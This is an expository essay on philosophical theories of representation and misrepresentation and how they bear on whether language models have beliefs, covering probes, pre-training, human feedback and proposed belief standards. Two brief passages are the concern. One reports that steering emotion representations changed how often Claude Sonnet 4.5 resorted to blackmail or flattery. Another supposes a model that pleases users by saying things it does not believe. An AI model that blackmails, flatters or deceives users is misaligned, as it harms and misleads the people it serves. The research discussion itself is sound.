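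The same human belief can lead to different behaviours, so Papineau's earlier work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, also uses desires to explain what a belief is about. If I want food and go to the fridge, my belief has the content that there is food in the fridge, because my action will satisfy my desire if there is. But my success also depends on other beliefs being true, such as that the fridge is in the kitchen and that I can walk there, and on background conditions I may have no beliefs about, such as gravity and oxygen. Papineau proposes assigning truth conditions to whole sets of beliefs and then comparing the sets that contain a given belief. Critics doubt that this accounts for the background conditions.

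Paul Pietroski objected to consumer theories with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some kimu notice and approach red things, so they climb hills at dawn to look at the sunrise, which keeps them away from their only predators, the snorf. The state that makes them climb seems to be about red. On a consumer theory it is about the absence of snorf, even though kimu might walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Papineau replies that if the state only triggers this one kind of avoidance, it is not so strange to read it as about safety. If the kimu also used it to find apples or avoid blood, its content would have to explain their success in all these activities, and that content might well be "red". This reply suggests that a state's content becomes more definite as the state acquires more uses.

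### Looking at what produces the state

Karen Neander thought that for perception the producer matters more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she held that a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to, where responding means being caused to change. A system can be selected for a response only if it is capable of that response, so a property that never affects the senses cannot be part of the content. On this view the kimu see red. The bacteria's magnets would be about the magnetic field, because low oxygen does not turn a magnet.

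A further condition makes the state about the object rather than the light that reaches the retina. Evolution selected visual systems for responding to that light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

Neander's theory does allow errors. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch experimenters' hands and even their own limbs, and so misrepresent them as small, dark, moving things. But the theory implies that a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a passing speck of mud. Papineau thinks this implication is wrong, and traces it to the assumption that a healthy organ cannot fail merely because its environment is unhelpful. The theory also applies only to perception. Tomorrow cannot cause today's thoughts about it, so some other account must explain how those thoughts can be about tomorrow, and probably how most beliefs get their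 content.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution uses neither functions nor history. He observed that cows trigger the horse symbol only because they sometimes look like horses, whereas horses would trigger it whether or not cows did. The connection with cows depends on the connection with horses, but not the reverse, and so the symbol means "horse":

1. If horses did not cause the symbol, cows on dark nights would not cause it.
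2. If cows on dark nights did not cause the symbol, horses still would.

If the symbol really meant "horse or cow", neither connection would depend on the other.

Cummins objects that no single way of reading these conditionals makes both true. Horses cause a horsey look, which causes the symbol, and cows on dark nights produce the same look. Either link in each chain could break. If the look stopped causing the symbol, cows would no longer trigger the symbol, as (1) requires, but neither would horses, which contradicts (2). If cows stopped producing the look, perhaps because the person bought a torch, horses would still trigger the symbol, as (2) requires. But if horses stopped producing the look, perhaps because of a disfiguring disease, cows on dark nights would still trigger the symbol, which contradicts (1). Fodor must therefore assume a different kind of break for each conditional.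 Cummins admits that this is not a refutation, but he doubts that anything so contrived explains why the symbol means what it does.

Cummins also describes a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that children practise on shrews. Broomhilda has never seen a mouse and could not recognize one. She forms an inner symbol because the tribe needs mice, but the symbol would never have become connected with mice if she had not practised on shrews. Neither its connection with mice nor its connection with shrews is more basic, yet the symbol means "mouse". Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins finds this reply ad hoc.

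### Shea's task functions

Shea's account keeps functions but drops the requirement that every representation have a separate producer and consumer, which suits highly interconnected brains. It starts from the outcomes a system produces. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, an outcome is robust if the system brings it about in response to a range of inputs and external conditions. It is stabilized if the system now tends to produce it because of natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's past contribution to the organism's survival. Shea calls outcomes that are both robust and stabilized task functions, and he also allows functions that come from a designer.

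The system must have internal components that correlate with features of the environment, or whose relations to one another mirror relations outside, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. A component's content comes from the correlations or correspondences that explain how the system achieves the outcome. The firing of a rat's hippocampal cells correlates with many things, but its correlation with the rat's location explains how the rat finds food, so the firing represents location and can misrepresent it.

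Shea's requirements are not very demanding. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light meets the robustness condition, though barely. Tyler Burge argues that theories which count plants and bacteria as representing things are too liberal, because describing them this way adds nothing to our explanations of what they do. Shea also sets aside beliefs and desires, and offers his theory for the simpler representations that neuroscientists study. The theory could show how a system's internal state can be false without showing that the state is a belief.

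### What is the frog's detector about?

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their natural surroundings are usually insects. Fodor used this example to argue that functions do not determine content. If all the small, dark, moving things in a frog's pond were flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have helped its ancestors equally, and we could describe its detector's function either way. Even if some of those things were not flies, natural selection favoured a whole chain of effects. The detector responded to dark specks, which helped the frog catch insects, which fed it, which helped it reproduce.

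Papineau answers with the notion of a specific function. The heart helps to circulate oxygen, but if the blood lacks oxygen the fault may lie with the lungs. Its specific function is to pump blood, the most immediate effect that it has the job of producing. Likewise, the frog's prey-catching system has the specific function of catching insects, since it is not at fault if the frog then fails to digest them. Nicholas Agar and Manolo Martínez have proposed still other contents. The accounts disagree about when the frog is wrong:

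| Account | Content of the frog's state | Frog snaps at a speck of dirt | Frog snaps at a dangling morsel of meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | wrong | right |
| Papineau | a flying insect | wrong | wrong |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | right | right |
| Agar | small, dark, moving frog food | wrong | right |
| Martínez | a fly | wrong | wrong |

Each theory gives the frog's signal a definite content, so the difficulty is choosing between theories. Some philosophers think we need not choose. Karl Bergman argues that the signal's content is indeterminate, but harmlessly so, like the meaning of a vague word, and that there are good reasons to think human beliefs are not indeterminate in this way. Frogs seem to use separate channels of visual information for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats, so the prey signal has only one use. If the kimu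 story is a guide, a state with many uses is open to fewer rival descriptions.

### A duplicate without a history

Davidson imagined a freak accident in a swamp producing an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks, talks and jokes like Davidson. But he has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so on historical accounts of function, none of his parts has a function. Standard teleosemantic theories therefore imply that, at first, none of his states is true or false, which most people find hard to believe.

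Millikan and Neander accept the conclusion. They compare the intuition that Swampman has beliefs to the thought, natural in 1700, that there could be water that was not H₂O. Papineau instead says that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, where every system that represents anything has a history of selection. On his view, an imaginary exception doesn't refute the theory, just as imaginary water that isn't H₂O doesn't refute chemistry. He concedes that the theory would be false if a Swampman actually turned up.

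Opponents reply that the present fit between Swampman's states and his surroundings explains his successes. Papineau answers that we could define a watch by its present correlation with the time and ignore the watchmaker, but we would gain nothing, since every real watch has a designer whose purposes we need to consider to understand its parts. That is a good reason to study history, but it doesn't show that history is part of what representation is. Bence Nanay defines functions by what would contribute to an organism's fitness, which lets Swampman's states have content, but critics have attacked this theory of functions.

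### Being wrong every time

The disjunction problem concerns occasional mistakes. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) argues that theories that can allow for these still have trouble with mistakes that everyone always makes. A state reliably misrepresents a property if it represents things as having the property, most or all of them lack it, and it would misrepresent them in the same way again in similar circumstances. Similarly, a bad aptitude test may give a student the same score every time without measuring aptitude. Mendelovici's main example is colour. Perhaps objects do not have the simple colours we see them as having, and our experiences instead respond to how their surfaces reflect light.

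Such an error could be useful. You can find your red car in a car park as long as it looks the same each time, even if nothing is really red. If experiences of red help us by tracking reflectance, they probably helped our ancestors in the same way. A teleosemantic theory then implies that these experiences correctly represent reflectance. The theory can allow a lasting error only if the world has changed since our ancestors' time, and even that error would tend to disappear as selection gave the experience a new content. Fodor's theory has a similar difficulty, because the connection between reflectance and the experience is strong and does not seem to depend on any connection with real colours.

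Mendelovici objects that a theory of representation should not settle whether colours are real, but does not claim that they are unreal. If the theory is right, we could infer that colours exist from the usefulness of colour experiences, without examining the surfaces of objects. Defenders can reply that colour experiences represent reflectances. Mendelovici answers that other evidence about content, including introspection, behaviour and neural data, might favour the view that they represent simple colours instead.

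One of Mendelovici's own examples suggests that the problem may be milder for beliefs. People seem to represent heaviness as a property of the object alone, although weight depends on gravity. The mistake does no harm when someone looks for a dictionary in a dark room, but it leads them to expect the dictionary to be hard to lift on the moon. Under a consumer theory that covers all the uses of a belief, that failed expectation could count as evidence that the belief is false.

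### How much weight misrepresentation can bear

Most of these philosophers treat the capacity for error as essential to representation. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, accepts talk of misrepresentation, but only relative to a task we want to explain. For example, part of the visual system computes how sharply light intensity changes across the retina. Scientists say its output represents the edges of objects because they want to explain how people see their surroundings. If the mechanism responds to a shadow in dim light, they say it misrepresents the shadow as an edge, even though it has performed its usual calculation correctly.

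Egan calls descriptions in terms of edges an "intentional gloss". They help us see how the calculation contributes to vision, and theorists choose them partly for convenience. On a planet where light behaved differently, an identical mechanism might track shadows, and scientists there would describe it as representing shadows. Egan thinks it is futile to search for the single correct content of the frog's state, because no natural relation picks out one candidate.

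If Egan is right, the fact that we can describe a state as mistaken is weak evidence that it has a content of its own. But the argument concerns the mechanisms that computational theories of the mind describe, and does not show that people's beliefs have no definite content. Egan also agrees with Millikan and Papineau that correlation is not enough to give a structure content, and that its content depends on how the system uses it.

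All these accounts need something beyond correlation to distinguish correct from incorrect representation. Dretske looked for it in learning and function, Millikan and Papineau in successful use, Neander in the responses that evolution selected, Fodor in the dependence of one causal connection on another, Shea in the outcomes that a system robustly achieves, and Egan in the task that a scientist sets out to explain. A truth probe's training labels also provide a standard, but the researchers set it. The model's own state can be false only if there is a standard for its correctness that does not come from the labels, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model's training provides one.

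## Does training give a language model states that aim at truth?

Suppose a probe returns 0.9 for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and that it reads a state the model itself relies on. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on the state's function. The state has failed if its function is to register which sentences are true, because the capital is Canberra. But if its function is only to help predict the next word, it may be working perfectly, since people often write as though Sydney were the capital.

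On most theories of misrepresentation discussed above, such jobs come from selection, learning or design. Training a language model is a process of this kind, so we need to ask what it selects for.

### What pre-training selects for

Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts a language model's weights to reduce its cross-entropy on a very large body of text. This penalty is calculated as it is for a probe, but with the next token in place of the label.

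Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 100 times in the training text, in contexts that the model cannot tell apart. "Sydney" follows 60 times and "Canberra" 40 times. If the model gives "Sydney" the probability *p* and "Canberra" the rest, its average penalty is

−0.6 log₂ *p* − 0.4 log₂ (1 − *p*).

The average penalty is lowest when *p* = 0.6, where it is about 0.97 bits. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of about 3.99 bits, so training would lower that probability even though "Canberra" is the right answer.

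Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies Shea's account of task functions to this process. Pre-training adjusts the weights according to how probable the words are. True continuations are often probable, but when a false one is more probable, pre-training does not select against it. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people have heard the news. A model that still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" gets the capital wrong but correctly predicts what people write. Williams counts this as success for a model that has only been through pre-training. By the same reasoning, such a model succeeds in completing the Australian sentence with "Sydney" whenever "Sydney" is the more likely word.

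### Truth as a means to prediction

Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about pre-training. They argue that it resembles natural selection closely enough to give functions to a model's weights, since it keeps configurations that reduce prediction error, as natural selection keeps traits that increase fitness. They see no reason why it should matter to a theory of content that mutations are random and training adjustments are not. Both processes supply a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

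The goal of training is still to predict words, and some critics infer that models cannot represent anything beyond words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text. For example, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Levinstein has also defended this reply in work with Daniel Herrmann. A system can track the truth as a means to another goal.

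Natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving offspring, and it has no separate preference for accurate brains. But an animal that remembers where the water is tends to leave more offspring, so selection has produced brains that keep track of water. If only direct selection for accuracy could produce states that track the truth, people would have no true or false beliefs either.

This defeats the general inference, but it doesn't show that any particular state tracks truth, which is hardest to show for common misconceptions. Whether a stream is dry doesn't depend on what other animals think, but the text a model has to predict contains people's mistakes, and the model must reproduce them to predict well. Information that Canberra is Australia's capital helps it predict an atlas, and information that people say "Sydney" helps it predict a careless quiz answer.

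Williams describes one way a model could track the truth and still predict false text. It could start from the actual relations between countries and capitals, then move its answer away from the truth when a passage seems to be written by someone who is bad at geography. The function of the state at the first step would be to match the world, so that state would be wrong if it paired Australia with Sydney. Another model could write exactly the same text by going straight from the word "Australia" to the words that usually accompany it. It would have no state whose function was to match geography, so its leaning towards "Sydney" would not be an error.

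### How to tell the two models apart

Relations among a model's activations can mirror relations among things, which is one kind of evidence that the model represents the world. For example, activations for words that name similar colours tend to lie close together. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 the numerical codes of some reddish colours. The model could then give roughly the right codes for blues.

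Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies. The match between activations and colours might also be a side effect of how people use words. If people use the words for similar colours in similar ways, a model that tracks only word use will end up with a map that resembles the colours. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even when many models share the same structure, this similarity does not determine what their states are about. Models trained on the same text could all have picked up the same misconception about Australia.

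According to Williams, a correspondence gives a state its content only if the model exploits it, meaning that later processing is sensitive to the internal structure and the model's success depends on how well that structure matches the external one. Researchers could test for this by adjusting the activations to fit the real pairing of countries with capitals more closely, and separately adjusting them to fit the statistics of which names occur together. The pairing and the statistics differ for countries such as Australia, whose name may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Whichever adjustment improved performance more would show which correspondence the model exploits.

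But the right measure of performance depends on the model's training. Williams thinks a model that has only been through pre-training should be judged by the probability of its words, and one that has learned to give truthful answers by whether those answers are true. An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 came close to this design. They pushed a model's activations for a city's name away from the values that matched its true latitude and longitude, and the model became worse at saying which country the city was in. Pushing the activations towards the right values helped only a little. As Williams notes, the researchers scored the models on truth even though they had only been through pre-training, and did not try changing the activations' fit with word statistics for comparison.

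### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look mainly to the later stages of training for a connection between a model's states and the world. Their title adapts a puzzle that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 about programs that manipulate symbols by rules. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters and find others, but it seems they will never learn what any of them refers to. A language model computes with vectors (lists of numbers), but it too seems to connect text only with more text. The problem is whether its states refer to things in the world by themselves, or only because people interpret them that way.

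Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two requirements from theories of content. One is a causal connection that carries information about the thing represented. They think language models have this indirectly, because people who interact with the world wrote the text they are trained on. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because of what others have told us.

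The other requirement is a history that gives the model a function involving the world, so that its states can be wrong about the world. They call predicting the next token the model's proximate function, which by itself concerns only text. But a model may also have an ultimate function, a broader task that it carries out by predicting tokens. They look for such functions in three places.

**Human feedback.** After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several replies to a question, and people rank them by criteria such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people mark down the reply "Sydney" because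 it is false, the facts about Australia have helped to shape the model. The model then has the function of giving true answers, and "Sydney" is a failure to perform it. The model can have this function even if it often fails, just as the alarm states of prey animals represent predators even though the animals often react to predators that aren't there.

**Examples in a prompt.** Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt like "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Australia:" can set a task with its own standard, even for a model that nobody has fine-tuned. The resulting function would last only as long as the prompt. They also require the prompt to call for truth, at least implicitly, and this one may not do so clearly. Paris and Tokyo are also the best-known cities in their countries, so the disjunction problem returns: if the task is to name the best-known city, "Sydney" is a good answer.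 Adding "Brazil: Brasília" would help, because Brasília is the capital but not the best-known city.

**Games.** To predict the moves in game records well, a model may need to learn the game's rules. Its outputs would then be right or wrong about the game. This proposal, which they call more speculative, is the only one of the three that relies on pre-training alone. It does not extend to geography, where the training text may be wrong.

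A surprising consequence is that the case for states that aim at truth can be weaker for a model that processes images than for one that processes only text. CLIP, for example, was trained to match pictures with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière find nothing in that training that would give it a function involving the world.

Even if they are right about human feedback, people rank a model's replies, not its activations. Fine-tuning might leave a state in the middle layers that tracks how strongly people associate Australia with Sydney, and train later layers to override it. The model would then answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital. A probe on the middle layers might still classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, but the state would be tracking the association correctly. To show that the state was in error, researchers would need evidence that the model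 uses it to give true answers.

### Can fine-tuning make the difference?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that pre-training gives a model no function involving the world. A model could learn to predict texts very well in a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing, so success at prediction does not require a connection to the world. But many patterns in text about Australia exist because of facts about Australia, and a model that learns to predict that text may come to rely on those facts. The example of the artificial language shows that learning to predict text does not guarantee states that aim at truth, but does not rule them out.

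Grindrod also doubts that fine-tuning could supply what pre-training lacks. Fine-tuning is a relatively minor procedure, and language models already have most of their impressive abilities before it. GPT-3, released in 2020, outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks without any fine-tuning. Grindrod finds it odd that such a small step should decide whether a model's states are about anything.

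This is less odd on a theory that explains content by functions. Setting a clock takes far less time than building it, but determines whether the clock is meant to show the time in London or Sydney. On such a theory, content depends on what a process selects for, which need not depend on how much the process improves performance.

Grindrod himself proposes asking about the meaning of the words a model produces rather than its internal states. He adapts an account of names by the philosopher Gareth Evans. People who deal directly with a person or place keep up the practice of using its name, and others can use the name by drawing on that practice, as we do with "Aristotle". Language models only borrow names in this way, but they can still use them to refer to things. On this account, when a model writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the sentence is about Sydney and is false. But the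 same sentence would also be false in a badly edited atlas, and atlases have no beliefs. So the account explains how a model's output can be false, but it doesn't show that any of the model's internal states are false.

### Truth or the raters' opinion?

A further worry about human feedback is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most raters think that Sydney is Australia's capital, they will rank "Sydney" above "Canberra", and fine-tuning will reinforce the misconception. The training history then fits two descriptions. The model may have acquired the function of saying what is true, in which case "Sydney" is an error, or the function of saying what raters accept, in which case it is not.

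Williams's account favours truth, because raters compare what a reply says with what they believe about the world. Their beliefs about simple facts are usually right, so the truth of the rewarded replies helps to explain why raters rewarded them. Truth can't explain the reward when raters share a misconception, but the developers' purpose may help in those cases. If the developers want truthful answers and instruct raters accordingly, the model could get its function partly from them, as a fuel gauge gets its function from its builders. A rater who rewards "Sydney" has then made a mistake by the developers' standard.

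### From representing to believing

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that even if a model represents Sydney as the capital, it remains open whether the model believes it. According to the paper, belief differs from other representational states because its standard of correctness is truth. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are, but a belief that you are would be defective even if it made you more confident in the kitchen.

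They argue that no state of a purely pre-trained model has this standard. Its states are supposed to help model the training text, and they are defective only if they do this badly. Even if the model builds a detailed internal picture of the world, a simpler but inaccurate picture would not be defective if it made the text easier to learn. A pre-trained model's state could therefore falsely represent Sydney as the capital of Australia without being defective, which would make it more like imagining than believing.

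Fine-tuning for truthfulness could change this, and so could two other kinds of training. A model might receive images from a camera, so that its states respond to its surroundings much as ours respond to what we see. Or developers might deliberately choose its training text for being true. Text that merely happened to be true would not give the model's states the function of being true. If a sentence calling Sydney Australia's capital slipped into the chosen text, and the model's state came to agree with it, that state would be defective. Hofweber and colleagues do not claim to know exactly what is needed, and they note that a camera, too, may connect a model only with how things appear.

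The comparison with evolution raises a problem for Hofweber and colleagues' argument about pre-training. Evolution would have favoured a false belief that helped people have more children, but that belief would still be defective. If truth can be the standard for a state that evolved because it aided reproduction, then usefulness for prediction does not by itself prevent truth from being the standard for a model's state. They could answer that the function of perception is to be accurate, and that human beliefs inherit their standard from it. But perception presumably acquired that function because accuracy was useful. The argument about pre-training is strongest against models that go straight from "Australia" to the words that accompany it, and weaker against a model with a separate step whose function is to get the capitals right.

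The answer also affects whether a model should be consistent. The training text contains both the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital and the claim that Canberra is. If a model's states only have to fit the text, they can reflect both claims without error, but if they aim at truth, at least one of the states is wrong. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model is required both to fit its text and to aim at truth, so when it contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it has failed to be rational or has learned its training text accurately.

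Having truth as a standard is at most a minimum requirement for belief, since a fuel gauge meets it and has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs, chiefly because a slight change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying things it does not believe.

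## Standards proposed for belief in language models

A fuel gauge can be wrong without believing anything, so researchers need more than the possibility of error to say that a model believes a sentence. Philosophers have proposed several sets of conditions for language models. Harding's conditions apply to the representation of any property of a text, including grammatical ones, while Herrmann and Levinstein's apply specifically to belief. All three wanted conditions that researchers could test on a real model.

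### Harding's three criteria

Harding imagines that developers have fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and that it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in BERT represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them. Harding uses this example to motivate the three criteria mentioned earlier: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding thinks most philosophers of cognitive science accept some version of these criteria, and concentrates on turning each into a test.

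The test for information is a successful probe, meaning one whose average cross-entropy on new sentences stays below some chosen threshold.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers remove it and see whether the model does worse. But nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so it is unclear what to remove. Harding proposes using probes as stand-ins for the later layers. Researchers train several successful probes of a kind that the later layers might resemble, such as small linear ones, and look for a change to the activations that makes all of them less certain. If the change lowered the probability the probes gave "Toronto is in Canada" from 0.97 to 0.5, their uncertainty would rise from 0.19 bits to 1 bit. The change must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties roughly the same. Otherwise the model might do worse because the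 change also removed other information, such as which city the sentence mentions. Harding calls a change that meets both conditions an *ablate* intervention.

Removing the information must also make the model's output worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, its output may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular.

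To test for misrepresentation, researchers push the probes' readings towards a label of their choice. Harding calls this a *modify* intervention, or a *correct* intervention if the label is the true one. Harding measures the distance between a reading and a label with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the label is certain, this is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to it. If a probe gives "false" a probability of 0.1 for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the distance is 3.3 bits, and if the intervention raises that probability to 0.9, the distance falls to 0.15 bits. The activations misrepresented the property if correcting them improves the model's output in an expected way. In the imagined case, researchers would push the activations for "waltzes" towards "noun" and check whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence.

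Misrepresenting a property differs from not representing it at all. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, BERT could still reject a sentence, but not because it had misrepresented a noun as a verb.

Real experiments can only approximate these tests, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding therefore treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree. The tests also depend on a measure of better and worse output, which comes from the task researchers specify. Harding defines the measure this way to avoid deciding whether a model's states are about the world independently of our interpretation. But the choice of task matters for truth, as it did for Williams. If the task is to predict what people write, correcting the state for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may make the output worse, and then by Harding's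 test the state was not misrepresenting anything.

### Accuracy

Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a mechanism by which a model tags sentences as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and uses the tags when generating text. They judge a candidate state, together with a method of decoding it, by four standards. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They chose the standards so that a state meeting them would play the role of a belief inside the model and be useful to people trying to understand the model.

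A state meets the standard of accuracy if its decoded readings are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. If the readings are credences, Herrmann and Levinstein recommend a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. One version of it awards a credence of *x* in a sentence

1 − (1 − *x*)² points if the sentence is true, and 1 − *x*² points if it is false.

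Someone who is 70% confident can expect 0.79 points for announcing 0.7, but only 0.70 for announcing 1. The scoring rule is strictly proper because announcing one's actual confidence earns more points on average than announcing any other number.

One proposed standard is accuracy, because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. If a state were often wrong and its errors did not affect the model's performance, something else would have to explain the model's success, and the state would not be worth calling a belief.

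Herrmann and Levinstein compare their accuracy standard to the principle of charity, which Davidson and David Lewis used to explain how we can work out what a stranger believes. On Davidson's version, we must start by assuming that someone who speaks an unknown language is right about most things. We begin with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and leave subjects like monetary policy until later. Once we understand the speaker's words, we can discover that many of their beliefs are false. Similarly, Herrmann and Levinstein want researchers to establish a decoding method on easy questions before using it to look for systematic errors.

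An alternative is to require that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. Developers control the training text, so they could fill it with lies about Toronto, and a model that believed them would be reasonable but wrong. Lewis's version of charity is closer to this idea, since he thought we should attribute to people the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein find the alternative philosophically attractive but reject it as impractical, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They also think that true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success. They make a possible exception for models trained on artificial or specially selected text.

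Accuracy alone is too weak a standard because researchers can test it only on settled questions. True sentences about these questions are usually also accepted by scientists, believed by most Westerners and easy to check online. A probe could reach high accuracy by detecting any of these properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had found earlier that accurate probes failed on sentences containing "not". It is easy to add such sentences to the tests but much harder to remove every other property that goes along with truth. The questions we most want to ask a model, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins, cannot be in the test set because there is no agreed answer to compare the probe's output with.

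### Coherence

Coherence has two parts, consistency and richness. A model's on-or-off beliefs should be nearly logically consistent, and its credences should nearly obey the laws of probability. If the reading for "Toronto is in Canada" is 0.9, the reading for "Toronto is not in Canada" should be about 0.1. If the reading for "Paris is in France" is 0.95, the reading for "Toronto is in Canada and Paris is in France" should be between 0.85 and 0.9. Readings should also stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, although logic alone does not make them equivalent.

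Richness means that the decoding method must work on logical combinations of sentences. A probe fails this requirement if it works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" but gives nonsense when "and" joins them, even if all its readings for simple sentences are consistent.

Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for the coherence standard. First, a state that explains a model's success should roughly fit our best account of rational belief, and most theories of rational belief assume that a person's credences cover combinations of propositions and obey the laws of probability. Second, a measurement is unreliable if it changes when we reword the question. Third, coherence lets us treat the model as having a single view of the world. If it rated a claim as nearly certain in one phrasing and doubtful in another, we would not know what it believed.

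Coherence is a matter of degree, so it is useful to measure how far a set of readings is from being coherent. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) calculated this distance for 12 models, using probes that sort sentences into true, false and neither. They took pairs of sentences, such as two about where cities are, and also probed the statement "Given the first, the second". Then they checked whether a single assignment of probabilities could have produced all the readings. For any model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly consistent. But the typical change needed to make the readings consistent was only about 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for definitions of words. These results may make the models look more coherent than they are, because the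 researchers trained the probe for "given" statements on labels that already followed the logic they were testing.

Coherence has a practical advantage over accuracy, because we can test it without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences in the two possibilities should still add up to 1. However, coherence is also too weak by itself. A state that tracked what is true in an imaginary world where Toronto is in Peru would be perfectly coherent, and one that tracked what most Westerners believe would be roughly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein make this objection to the contrast-consistent method, which searches a model's activations for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1.

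### Uniformity

For a representation to be uniform, the same method must decode it in every subject, so that a probe trained on the locations of cities also works on the sizes of numbers or on people's suitability for a job. A model would be perfectly uniform if it had a single truth direction, at one layer, for every sentence. At the other extreme, a model would have no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall between the two. Uniformity also fails if a model uses the same direction in two subjects but reverses it, so that the end that marks truth for cities marks falsehood for numbers.

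The main reason to require uniformity is that researchers want to use probes on questions they cannot answer themselves, but can train and test them only where the answers are known. If researchers had good evidence that a representation was uniform across subjects, they could rely on probes of it in new ones.

Whether a representation counts as uniform depends partly on how good our methods are. Some evidence suggests that probes work better at later layers when sentences are more complex, perhaps because a model must judge each half of a sentence joined by "and" before it can judge the whole. A probe that reads only one layer would then work better on some sentences than on others. But if researchers knew which layer to read for each sentence, the same representation would count as uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the standard does not weaken as methods improve, because decoding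 must always work across subjects, but what it takes to meet the standard changes.

A method can decode a property uniformly across topics even if the property has nothing to do with belief. For example, a probe for whether a sentence is in English might work equally well for sentences about cities and about plants.

### Use

A state meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use if the model tends to rely on it to determine its output, in the way that people rely on beliefs to guide their actions. The usual test is to change the state and watch the output. Suppose a model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" are far along the truth direction. If researchers push them towards falsehood and the model then gives worse advice about what to take out in the rain, that is evidence that the model uses the state.

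A belief's effect on a model's output is harder to predict than a grammatical feature's. If researchers edit the activations for "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" instead of "are". But what a model does with the belief that umbrellas keep people dry depends on its goals and other beliefs, as in the earlier example of the traveller who asks about currency. Nobody understands the overall way a language model combines these factors, so there is no comprehensive test of use.

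The standard of use most directly distinguishes a belief from information that a model contains but does not use, but a state can influence a model without being a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies all four standards to representations of emotions. Researchers had found that changing such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed how often it resorted to blackmail or flattery. Zare counts this as strong evidence of use, but only in the weak sense that the representations affect what the model does. The standard of accuracy does not apply, because fear can be appropriate or inappropriate to a situation but not true or false. So to show that a model uses a state as a belief, researchers need evidence about what kind of difference the state makes to the model's behavior.

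### Stability over time

The four standards concern a model at a single moment, but we also expect people's beliefs to persist from one day to the next and to change in sensible ways when they learn something. The standard Bayesian rule for this is conditionalization. If P₀ gives someone's credences today, and the strongest thing they learn overnight is E, then their credence tomorrow in any proposition A should be

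P₁(A) = P₀(A | E).

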